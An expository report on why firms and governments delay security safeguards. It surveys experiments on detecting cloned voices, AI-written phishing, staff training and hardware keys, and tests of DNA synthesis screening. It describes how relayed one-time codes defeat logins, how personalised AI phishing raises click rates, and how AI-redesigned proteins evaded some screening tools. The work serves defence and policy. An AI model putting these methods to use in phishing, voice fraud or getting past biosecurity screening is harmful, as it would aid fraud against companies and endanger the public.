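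Criminals have trouble identifying profitable targets. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 must pay off, the criminal needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. Mammograms, after decades of refinement, come out positive about 14 times as often in women with breast cancer as in women without it, according to figures Herley cites. Stolen money is also hard to cash out. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with stolen bank passwords needs "money mules", who receive the money and send it on by a route that nobody can reverse. Each mule can be used only once or twice.

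Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, add that criminals who attack a whole population must make a profit across all of it, so one careless user isn't enough to make the method worthwhile. In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley points out that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so a criminal who must work on each victim ignores nearly everyone outside that group.

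If this explanation is right, even institutions that bear all their own losses will go without safeguards while attacks are rare. They will adopt safeguards once they have good reason to expect attacks, and a credible warning should be enough. Firms that still do nothing when they know attacks are common and would bear the loss themselves are evidence against this explanation.

### Waiting because others bear the loss

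An externality is a loss that falls on someone other than the party who could have prevented it. Anderson and Schneier (2005), in *Economics of Information Security*, argue that many security systems fail more because of externalities than for technical reasons. Hospital administrators bought medical-records systems with good billing features but weaker protection for patients' privacy. In Britain and the Netherlands, poor regulation let banks pass the cost of cash-machine fraud on to customers.

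American banks generally had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks often avoided refunds by insisting that their cash machines were secure. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, perhaps because staff who could dismiss complaints had little reason to be careful. Externalities can therefore lead an institution to spend badly as well as too little.

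Losses that fall on others also raise the break-even attack rate. In the earlier call-back example, the calls paid for themselves at a 7.6% yearly chance of attack. If the firm bore only a fifth of each loss, the break-even chance would be 38%. A liability shift, a rule that moves the cost of a successful attack onto the party able to prevent it, would bring it back to 7.6%, so the calls could become worthwhile without any rise in attacks.

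When several parties share a defence, some can also free ride on the others. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses the example of a city wall. If the wall's strength depends on everyone's combined work, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all of it and the others do none. If attackers climb the lowest stretch, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the height for everyone, because nobody benefits from building higher. In that case, adding parties makes the city less safe, because it becomes more likely that one of them finds building expensive.

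Synthesis screening is close to this weakest-link case, because an attacker turned away by one manufacturer can order from the laxest one. Varian also shows that the right legal remedy depends on how the parties' efforts combine. When protection depends on their total effort, it is enough to make the party that can prevent the failure at the lowest cost pay for the damage. When it depends on the weakest link, courts need a standard of due care, and only those who fall below it should pay. For stolen personal data, Murphy and Stone similarly propose a legal minimum for security and a right for consumers to sue firms that fail to take reasonable care.

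Another party's carelessness can also make a firm's own protection less valuable. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) uses the example of airline baggage. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 had been checked in on another airline and transferred. The paper's numbers apply equally well to two firms with linked computer networks. Each firm would lose $1,000 in an attack and can buy protection for $95. An unprotected firm has a 10% chance of being attacked through its own entrance. If its partner is unprotected, the firm also faces a 20% chance of an attack through the link, which its own protection can't stop. A second attack does no further damage.

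| Expected cost to one firm | Partner protected | Partner unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Buys protection | $95 | $295 |
| Goes without | $100 | $280 |

The $280 is $100 for attacks through the firm's own entrance plus 90% of $200 for attacks through the link, which add damage only if the firm has escaped a direct attack. If the partner is protected, buying protection saves $5. If the partner is unprotected, buying protection costs $15 more than going without. Each firm therefore does best by copying the other, and two unprotected firms can remain unprotected at $280 each, even though they would pay only $95 each if both bought protection. A fine of just over $15 for going without would lead both to buy it. If protection cost between $100 and $280, neither firm would buy it even if the other did, although both would gain from a binding agreement to buy it.

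The 20% figure makes the argument look stronger than it is. Kunreuther and Heal define the figure as the chance that an airline passes a bomb it has already accepted to its partner. An unprotected airline that accepts a bomb 10% of the time therefore passes one on only 2% of the time. With 2% in the table, buying protection is the better choice whatever the partner does.

The problem comes back when many firms are linked. If a firm has 49 unprotected partners, each with a 2% chance of passing on an attack, it should pay at most about $37 for protection that would be worth $100 to a firm with no partners. Kunreuther and Heal prove that where one compromised computer can infect all the others, the most a firm should pay falls towards zero as the number of unprotected computers grows.

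Call-backs are different, because another firm's carelessness doesn't weaken them. They are more like the burglar alarms that Kunreuther and Heal discuss. When a house has an alarm and a sign saying so, burglars go to a neighbour's house instead, so the owner gets the full benefit and the neighbour is worse off. LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars, instead deters thieves from stealing any car, because they can't tell which ones have it. Kunreuther and Heal cite a finding that its buyers get less than 10% of the total benefit.

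If externalities explain the delay, a rise in attacks will change little by itself. Safeguards will spread when a law, an insurer or a trade association shifts the losses onto the firms that could prevent them, and firms that lose their own money will adopt safeguards earlier than firms that lose other people's. The argument is strong for DNA screening and linked networks but much weaker for a company that fails to check its own wire transfers.

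### Waiting because governments cannot coordinate

Neither explanation covers a government that has the evidence, would benefit from acting and still doesn't. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan offer a reason in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson. To build resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, the US government would have to pass laws, find money, get agencies to work together, set up early warning and pass information to the hospitals, schools and utilities that need it. Each step gives somebody a chance to block or delay the rest, and they think decades of added procedure have left the federal government bad at such work.

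Restricting AI companies is much easier to start than building resilience. The president can do it alone, for example by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the executive branch powers over private industry. The burden also falls mainly on the companies that make the risky product, which Kapoor and Narayanan say makes restriction morally satisfying. They still favour resilience, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would give little extra time to prepare. They argue that the obstacle is the political process, since they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that supporters of both approaches favour, such as transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers.

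On this account, the number of bodies that must agree matters more than cost or attack rates. Safeguards that need several agencies and a budget should arrive later than those one authority can impose, even if they are cheap. The rule that federally funded researchers must buy DNA from manufacturers with robust screening fits this pattern, since the executive branch can attach conditions to its own grants. But it complicates Kapoor and Narayanan's contrast, because it is a resilience measure that doesn't need many agencies. Their essay also covers only one national government and doesn't compare it with countries where fewer bodies can block a decision. The account also does little to explain missing call-backs, since a firm doesn't need anyone else's permission to phone its own chief executive.

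### What cheaper attacks do to the case for waiting

Murphy and Stone accept that many firms were right to wait while skilled criminals were scarce and the police sometimes caught them. In those conditions, a firm that went a year without damage had no reason to raise its security budget for the next. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove these limits on attackers by running much of the attack itself, coaching people with little training and hiding the habits that investigators use to identify a culprit. They expect most of the newly exposed firms to respond only after suffering serious damage.

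The argument depends on attackers using AI, which Murphy and Stone list as an assumption. AI capabilities must keep improving, and criminals must get models that will help them. There is good evidence that such help is available. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, one of the two exploited several serious software flaws within hours, working only from the published descriptions and the history of the code. This doesn't show that many criminals have changed their methods, but at least some seem to have. The gang in the November 2026 indictment allegedly used cloned voices against thousands of companies.

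By Herley's arithmetic, if AI made attacks so cheap that one success in 2,000 was enough, instead of one in 20, a sign used to pick out good targets would need to be only five times as common among them as among others. Plenty of public information meets that standard. Varian's model of a single attacker and defender has a similar threshold. The attacker gives up if the defender's cost of effort, relative to the value of what it protects, is lower than the attacker's cost relative to the value of the prize. If AI pushes the attacker's ratio below the defender's, the attacker keeps attacking and the defender has to do everything it can. A modest fall in the cost of attacking can therefore have a large effect on a firm close to the threshold.

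But labour was never the only limit on theft. AI doesn't supply money mules, and if cashing out is the main bottleneck, cheaper break-ins will produce fewer extra thefts than Murphy and Stone fear. Ransomware avoids part of this problem because the victim pays the criminal directly in cryptocurrency. Poor profits may discourage criminals, but they don't limit the harm an attack can do. The WannaCry worm of 2017 collected only about $250,000 in ransom but did more than $4 billion of damage.

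A larger number of attacks also doesn't require an equally large increase in defence. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models an attacker who must get past several independent defences. If each one stops 80% of attempts, adding three more cuts successes to less than a hundredth, which would offset a hundredfold rise in attacks. In another version, attackers learn, so a defence they have broken stays broken for the rest of their campaign. With 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5% chance of detecting each attempt, 100,000 such attackers together have less than a 5% chance of achieving even one breach. Lohn also notes that defenders can slow an attack with human approvals, throttled transfers and account lock-outs. These results depend on the defences failing independently, but two employees who have heard the same false story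 don't fail independently. Lohn gives good reason to think that firms can cope if they respond.

Murphy and Stone's claim that firms will respond late doesn't follow from the theory of rational waiting. In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm's best level of spending rises as soon as the chance of attack rises, before anything has happened to the firm. A firm that responds only after damage must have either failed to notice the change or noticed it and failed to act.

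A firm that relies on its own experience can easily miss a rise in risk. If its yearly chance of attack has risen from 1% to 10%, it still has a 59% chance of seeing no attack in the next five years. A bank or insurer with 1,000 such customers would see about 100 attacks in the first year, up from ten. Sharing these figures could therefore correct much of the error if managers acted on statistics about other firms, but experiments on how people handle rare risks give some reason to doubt they would.

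The case Murphy and Stone describe at greatest length is the failure to act at Equifax, the American credit-reporting company. Equifax knew that its rival Experian had suffered a breach of similar size a few years earlier. An internal audit had found eight weaknesses in how Equifax installed security updates and set dates for fixing them. In March 2017 the government warned the company about a serious flaw in some web software. Staff updated most systems within days but missed one old application, and intruders came in through it in May. Equifax took 76 days to notice and lost the records of about 148 million Americans. More information would not have helped much, since managers already knew from the audit what to fix. Responsibility was split between two executives, and much of the harm fell on people who were not the company's customers, as the theory of externalities would suggest.

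Murphy and Stone also argue that a late response will be slow and expensive, because many firms will be looking for scarce security specialists at once and rebuilding old systems takes years. This is a strong objection to delaying software repairs, but it applies unevenly to low-tech safeguards. A firm can introduce call-backs within a week without a specialist, so it loses little by waiting unless the first fraud is very large, as it was in Hong Kong. A water utility has to redesign equipment, hold drills and find extra staff before it can separate its pumps from the internet and run them by hand. If it starts only after the first attack, it may still be unprotected when the next one comes.

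## Controlled experiments on impostors, stolen logins and rare risks

### Can people hear a cloned voice?

Firms would have little need to call anyone back if their accounts staff could hear that a caller's voice was cloned. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested whether people can detect cloned voices in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, using 604 online listeners and recordings of 220 people. They made the clones from only two short recordings of each speaker, with the instant cloning service of ElevenLabs, a voice-software company.

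About half of the listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener said "same person" every time. When one clip was a clone of that person's voice, the median listener still said so 83% of the time. The figure was 11% for two different people with similar voices, so listeners weren't simply answering "same person" for every pair. The other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They got 67% of the real clips and 61% of the clones right, where guessing would give 50%.

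The paired test is closer to a real fraud. A clerk who gets a call that seems to be from the boss will at most wonder whether the caller is the boss, and probably won't consider that software might be involved.

Listeners did better with longer and unscripted clips. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech and 77% for unscripted speech, so Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. The follow-up was too small to separate the effects of length and spontaneity. The advice may also fail against a scammer who speaks live through voice-changing software, because that speech is unscripted too.

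Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran a larger test as an online game, with 1,768 players and 138 voice systems, and compared the results with a 2021 version of the same game. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%. Accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, so players now mistake more than a third of them for fakes. Players did worst on voices from commercial services, which criminals can most easily buy, and spotted only 61% of them.

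The players were volunteers, mostly young, who knew they were listening for fakes and were told the right answer after every clip. Even so, the results show that listening would work badly as a payment check. If one caller in 1,000 were a clone and staff judged callers as the players judged clips, they would wrongly suspect about 359 genuine callers per 1,000 calls, or roughly 500 for every clone they caught.

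Listeners did worse in smaller studies. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 listeners the openings of scam calls about bank fraud, taxes and prizes, read by people and by AI voices. They were right 37.5% of the time, but the sample was small and the AI voices were generic, not clones of real people. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the synthetic parts of recordings. The participants did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech, and changing the instructions or labelling a clip's source had no overall effect.

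People's accuracy at detecting fake voices varies too much between studies for any single percentage to deserve much weight. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews the earlier studies and finds accuracy between 60% and 80% in most of them, but as low as 16% in one, for recordings that were only partly fake. The 55.5% average that Ashraf cites combines audio, images and video from a meta-analysis, which found an average of 62% for audio alone.

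The biggest limitation of these tests for judging workplace fraud is that the listeners mostly didn't know the person whose voice they heard. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* raises the possibility that a clone which fools strangers would not fool a partner or close friend. A clerk who speaks to the finance director every day might therefore do better than the listeners in any of these tests, but one who has heard the chief executive only in a recorded address probably wouldn't.

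### How well AI-written phishing works

The 54% click rate that Heiding's team measured for fully automated emails in 2024 has become the standard figure for AI phishing. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same rates. The study's design explains why the rate is so high. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* describes volunteers who signed up around universities for a $5 gift card and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. Each of the four groups had about 25 people, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. The human experts matched the AI's click rate, but they wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person.

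Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested the same idea on 7,741 staff of a German university. Their system searched the web for each email address, wrote a short profile of the person and composed a message tailored to them, for about three cents each.

| Type of email | Recipients | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
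| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a security researcher | 100 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues' experiment suggests that AI personalisation raises the click rate by closer to 50% than the near tripling they report. Their comparison overstates the effect because most of the generic emails went to staff about whom the web search had found nothing, and these people clicked less on every type of email. Among staff with public information, the click rate was 5.6% to 7.6% for the generic AI email and 6.3% to 12.7% for the personalised one, depending on how much information there was. The size of the gain is uncertain because each generic comparison group had only about 100 people.

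Other features of the experiment would tend to make AI phishing look less effective than it is. The university had warned its staff a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming. The researchers also used small open models on their own hardware, which were far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the researcher's 24.2% is a better guide to what current AI can do than the 10%. The university's commercial spam filter flagged one of the 3,949 emails they tested on it.

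### Training staff to spot it

Most large employers respond with training, usually a yearly online course plus simulated phishing emails that open a short lesson for anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. Every employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. After a click, four groups got different kinds of lesson and the control group got an ordinary error page.

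Trained staff clicked on phishing emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. In a firm of 1,000 people, that would prevent 17 clicks per campaign, though an attacker may need only one. The wording of the email mattered far more: 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, and 30.8% on one about vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56% of staff had clicked at least once. Staff who had just taken the yearly course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

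Part of the explanation is that staff completed only 24% of the training sessions and ended more than half within ten seconds. Employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, although they may have been more careful to begin with.

Making the lessons compulsory might help. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed about 1,300 employees of a European holding company who had to finish a lesson after each mistake before going back to work. Successful phishing fell by half within six months. But everyone had to train, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and the emails changed from month to month. Some templates caught nobody and one caught 36%, so a run of weaker emails could have produced much the same fall.

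*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) included a control group. At an American financial technology firm, 10.5% of staff clicked on phishing emails after compulsory training and 9.8% did without it. The data don't justify so firm a title, because the control group had only 462 people. On a rough calculation, the result is compatible with training that cuts clicks by two points, about what the hospital trial found. Training also seemed to cut clicks on the hardest emails by around nine points, which would matter if AI makes such emails normal, but that estimate depends on splitting the 462 into three smaller groups.

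Phishing simulations may even encourage clicking. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 17 campaigns at a university and estimated that clicking on one simulated email raised an employee's chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 points. They suspect that people who click and suffer no harm grow bolder. The study did not assign clicks at random, so the estimate depends on how well it accounted for some people being more prone to click than others. Lessons that urged staff to report suspicious emails largely removed the effect.

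Reporting seems more useful to teach. In the trial by Rozema and Davis, half of all reports arrived within 21 minutes. For about half of the emails that drew both reports and clicks, the first report came before the first click. A security team that acts on the first report can delete the message from everyone else's inbox.

### Why a hardware key resists a fake login page

Since some staff will always click, a firm also needs to limit what an attacker gains from someone who is completely fooled. Many firms ask for a password and then a six-digit code from a text message or an app. An attacker can get past both with a copy of the login page at a similar address:

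1. The employee types the password into the fake page, and the attacker's software immediately enters it on the genuine site.
2. The genuine site asks for the code, so the fake page asks for it too.
3. The employee types the code, the software passes it on before it expires, and the genuine site lets the attacker in.

The code proves only that whoever is logging in has the right digits. A hardware key works differently, because it answers to a web address:

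1. When the employee registers the key with the genuine site, say payroll.example, the key creates two linked numbers. It keeps the private one and gives the site the public one, and it files the pair under that address.
2. At each login, the site sends a fresh random number.
3. The browser passes this number to the key, together with the address of the page that is actually open.
4. If the key has a pair filed under that address, it uses the private number to sign the random one. The site checks the signature with the public number.

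If an employee opens a fake page at payro11.example, the browser reports that address to the key. The key has no private number for it, so it signs nothing, even if the employee believes the page is real. The attacker can copy the page and relay the random number but can't make the employee's browser report a false address. A passkey uses the same method but stores the private number on a phone or computer instead of a separate device.

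The best-known measurements come from Google. In a 2019 post on its security blog, Kurt Thomas and Angelika Moscicki reported how many attempts to take over accounts each protection had blocked:

| Protection | Automated attacks | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Approval prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

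These records come from real accounts, and nobody assigned the protections at random. People who buy a security key are probably more careful than average, which would make the keys look more effective than they are. Google's staff are a useful check because the company required them to use keys. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017.

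A wave of attacks in 2022 came closer to a natural experiment. The attackers sent text messages with links to fake login pages and relayed the codes that people typed. Rozema and Davis report 9,931 compromised accounts in over 130 organisations, in campaigns that ran into 2023. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reported that at least 76 of its employees got such messages and that three typed in their passwords. The attackers still couldn't log in, because Cloudflare required hardware keys.

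The usual weak point is the other login method that a site offers people who have lost their security key. Ulqinaku and colleagues (2021), in *Is Real-time Phishing Eliminated with FIDO?*, built a fake Google login page that steered people who used keys towards a weaker method, and 55% of the participants fell for it. Among the 100 most visited sites, every one that accepted keys also accepted another login method. A firm gets the full protection only if it removes the alternatives, and it must then help employees who lose their keys without letting in a caller who pretends to have lost one. Keys also can't stop a clerk who has logged in properly from paying a swindler.

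Inconvenience is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Microsoft said in 2025 that 98% of attempts to sign in with a passkey succeeded, compared with 32% with a password, although people who have set up a passkey may also be the ones who use their accounts most.

### The missing trial of call-backs

Call-backs lack comparable evidence. None of these experimenters gave clerks a call-back rule, phoned them in a cloned voice and counted the payments, and there appears to be no direct randomised trial. The 80% success rate in the earlier cost calculations was therefore an assumption.

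Call-backs should work when staff make them, because the clerk doesn't have to recognise an impostor. But a security key blocks a fake page automatically, whereas a call-back depends on the clerk deciding to hang up and dial. Staff may skip that step, much as the hospital employees closed their lessons within seconds. Suspicion isn't enough either. In research cited by Bhatti and colleagues, people often went along with scam callers after saying they were suspicious.

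A company with many branches could run a trial without much difficulty. It could introduce a compulsory call-back in half of them, chosen at random, and have testers phone every branch with fake payment requests. The company would learn how often staff skip the call, which is the figure most needed for the cost models.

### How people treat rare losses

Even a safeguard with good trial results needs approval from a manager who has never seen the attack. Psychologists have studied a simplified version of that manager's choice. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered 100 students in Israel choices between two gambles. Half of the students read the odds. The other half could sample the gambles for free, as often as they liked, by pressing two buttons on a screen, and then chose one to play for real.

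One of the six problems closely resembles buying a safeguard. Students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so the certain loss is slightly better. Of the students who had read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had learned by sampling. Each group had only 25 students, but choices shifted the same way in the other five problems. People who sampled chose as if rare outcomes mattered less than their odds warranted.

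The simplest explanation is that the students hadn't seen the rare outcome. The median student pressed the buttons about 15 times, or roughly seven times for each gamble. Someone who samples a gamble with a 10% chance of loss seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Fox and Hadar (2006) argued that this explains the result, because the students' choices fit ordinary theories of risk when the calculations use the frequencies they had seen. Rakow, Demes and Newell (2008) tested the idea by giving other people written odds that matched what each sampler had seen, and the two groups chose in much the same way.

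Ungemach, Chater and Stewart (2009) later had people sample each gamble 40 times, so that everyone saw rare outcomes at their true frequency, and found that the gap shrank but remained. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but that it persisted without them. The gap also depends on the kind of choice. Glöckner and colleagues (2016) found the reverse pattern with some gambles in which neither option was certain. Safeguards look more like the problems where the gap is strong, because their cost is certain and the attack isn't.

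Banks and insurers may not be able to correct firms' misjudgements just by sharing attack statistics, even if those misjudgements come mainly from small samples. Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011) gave people the written odds, then let them choose repeatedly and see the results. Their choices came to resemble those of people who had seen only the results. A manager who reads that one firm in ten suffers an attack each year, and then has four quiet years, may gradually come to trust the quiet years over the statistic.

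A company is worse placed than the students to judge a rare risk, because it sees only one outcome a year and can't choose to see more. The odds in the laboratory also stay fixed, whereas some of the ten years a firm looks back on came before cheap voice clones.

Much else about the experiments doesn't carry over to institutions, because the students decided alone and for small stakes. A company has auditors and insurers who may remind it of the odds every year, and its directors can adopt a rule that stays in force after they have stopped worrying. A hospital or utility may also skip a safeguard because others would bear the loss, whereas the students bore their own. The experiments make it plausible that managers undervalue protection after a quiet spell, but they don't show how many missing safeguards that explains. How institutions behave after real disasters is a better test.

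Rare attacks can also be harder for staff to catch. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking the Human*, had people work through 300 emails in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were most likely to succeed at 1%, although each person in that group faced only three of them. Real payment fraud is rarer still, so a firm that asks clerks to call back only when something seems wrong is relying on them to notice fraud when they are least likely to do so. Requiring a call for every change of bank details avoids this problem, provided clerks follow the rule.

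## Tests of DNA synthesis screening

Synthesis screening has been tested directly several times, which may not be true of call-backs. Some researchers have placed orders that a careful company should question and counted how many companies shipped them. Others have tested the screening software on its own.

### Why the order is the place to check

Synthetic DNA is DNA built chemically from a typed sequence instead of copied from a living thing. Researchers order it online for vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapies, and often receive it within days. AI can help somebody choose or design a sequence, but somebody still has to make the molecule. Making gene-length pieces with few errors is difficult, so most laboratories pay a specialist to do it, and the specialist can check the order before filling it.

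*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, describes a comparison of more than 200 places where defenders could step in, from pipettes to safety cabinets. None looked as promising as synthetic DNA. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it, and the sequence ordered can give evidence of the buyer's purpose, which an order for petri dishes doesn't. Only about 200 companies make gene-length DNA, and about 70% of them are in the United States, China and the European Union. The guide's writers work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds screening projects, so they have a stake in the ranking. But *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the think tank CSIS, also treats synthesis as one of two critical chokepoints, alongside safeguards on AI models.

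The other barriers are getting lower. Microbiologists spent $300,000 building poliovirus from scratch in 2002, and IFP puts the price of the same genetic material today at under $1,000. Skill is still a barrier. In the largest trial so far, 153 beginners spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with language models and some without. The models, from mid-2025, did not substantially help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, though the people who had them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the skill barrier is probably lower now.

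Synthesis is not the only route to a dangerous pathogen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science, reports the point by Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that there are many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch. IFP accepts this and regards collections of live pathogens as a comparably important chokepoint.

### From order to refusal

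A careful manufacturer first uses software to compare the ordered DNA sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Many companies label the results green, yellow or red, according to Big Think. Green means no threat, red is a serious warning, and yellow covers cases such as a harmless stretch of DNA that comes from a pathogen. A 2015 J. Craig Venter Institute report on companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group whose members promise to screen, found that about 5% of orders needed a closer look.

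Screening software works only as well as its definition of a dangerous sequence. CSIS counts 63 agents and toxins on the main US list of regulated pathogens, and about 150 once export controls are included. A fixed list can't contain a pathogen that nobody has seen before. Since 2024 a voluntary consortium of companies and scientists has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, but by June 2026 no government had issued a standard detailed enough for a company to apply.

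Staff then vet the customer by checking sanctions lists, publications and the institution the buyer claims to work for. A home address or personal email account may be enough for them to refuse the order. They also consider whether the order suits the buyer. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large American manufacturer, gives the example of a fungus specialist who suddenly orders viral sequences. Like a call-back, these checks rely on records that the buyer did not supply.

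If either check raises a flag, a person asks the customer what the DNA is for and whether the laboratory can handle it safely. Many flagged buyers have a good answer, since vaccine developers need pieces of viruses. The manufacturer should refuse a buyer without one, and may report the order to the authorities. The IGSC's protocol covers record keeping and reporting as well as the checks, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Without records, investigators could hardly trace misused DNA to the company that made it.

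### What the mock attackers found

In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported the best-known test of DNA manufacturers. With the FBI's knowledge, they had ordered pieces of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. No US law required the companies to refuse.

Those orders went out in 2023, before the US government had any rule on screening, so the count is weak evidence of how many companies would ship today. People in the field have also disputed how such tests are done. IFP replies that several unpublished studies, carried out with industry and government, also found screening too weak to stop a determined buyer. Its writers worked on one of these studies and reviewed two others, from 2023 and 2024. The researchers kept the studies private to avoid exposing particular weaknesses, which is sensible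 but leaves outsiders unable to check them. IFP's writers also ordered a short fragment of the Ebola genome in 2025, and it was shipped to their shared office without any questions. That was one order from one company, but it is more recent than the MIT exercise.

A group led by Microsoft tested the screening software instead of the companies. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, describes the work, which they later published in *Science* in October 2025. They used AI protein-design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 hazardous proteins, and ran the sequences through four screening tools. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. Not every tool could reliably detect the altered versions.

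The developers patched their tools while the project was still running, and the patched tools caught an average of 97% of the versions rated most likely to still work by computer measures. The remaining 3% may be less dangerous than they sound. When researchers made a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way, the proteins didn't reliably keep their function, according to IFP. But this is weak evidence, because the researchers made only a few proteins and the design tools dated from about 2023.

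The patches help only at companies that run the software and act on what it flags. The MIT exercise tested the whole process, including whether anyone asked questions about an order. IFP thinks evasion with AI is not the most pressing problem today, because a bad actor can find a company that doesn't screen.

A delivered mock order proves that one company's screening had a gap on one day, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to use that gap. No one is known to have built a bioweapon from synthetic DNA, and a real attacker would still have to turn the DNA into a working pathogen and spread it. In the break-even formula, these tests help estimate the share of attacks that screening stops, but not the attack rate, however many mock orders are placed.

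### What screening costs

In 2015, the Venter Institute put the cost of screening at $1.25 for a green sequence, $209 for a yellow one and $598 for a red one. If each order is one sequence and 5% need follow-up, screening costs an average of about $12 an order if every flag is yellow and $31 if every flag is red. At least nine-tenths of that pays for people to investigate flagged orders. False alarms are therefore the main expense, and Stewart's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* lists them among the chief flaws of current screening. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so an average screening cost of $12 to $31 is not trivial.

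Screening costs have fallen since 2015. Several tools for checking sequences are free, including the Common Mechanism from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Swiss nonprofit, and IFP says manufacturers can no longer credibly call sequence checks too expensive. Checking customers costs more because staff have traditionally done it by hand. In one study that IFP cites, a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. The saving would grow if researchers could prove their identity once and use the same credential with every manufacturer.

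The benefits are much harder to price. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe estimated that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. Most of that return is the expected savings from preventing pandemics, so it depends on an assumed chance of attack that nobody can measure. Even if the true benefit were only 30% of the estimate, the policy would still roughly break even.

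### Why careful firms lose, and how many screen anyway

Screening invites the free riding described earlier, since one company pays and everybody benefits, and thin margins make it worse. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024) reports that existing manufacturers sell close to cost and sometimes below it. A rival that skips screening can charge a little less and ship a little sooner. The preamble to the new US policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete against those that skip safeguards, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit.

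This explains why companies have asked for regulation. Twist Bioscience, IDT and Ginkgo Bioworks support a Senate bill that would make screening compulsory, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. In June 2026, manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed an open letter calling for a legal requirement, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

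Estimates of how widespread screening is differ because some measure synthesis capacity and others count companies. ChinaTalk reports that firms with roughly 80% of the world's capacity already screen voluntarily. A map by IBBIS, cited by Big Think, listed 69 companies known to screen in December 2025, 16 known not to, and more than 600 whose practices were unknown to outsiders. Large manufacturers mostly screen, so most orders probably get checked. But an attacker can choose a company that doesn't screen, so the count of companies matters more for preventing attacks.

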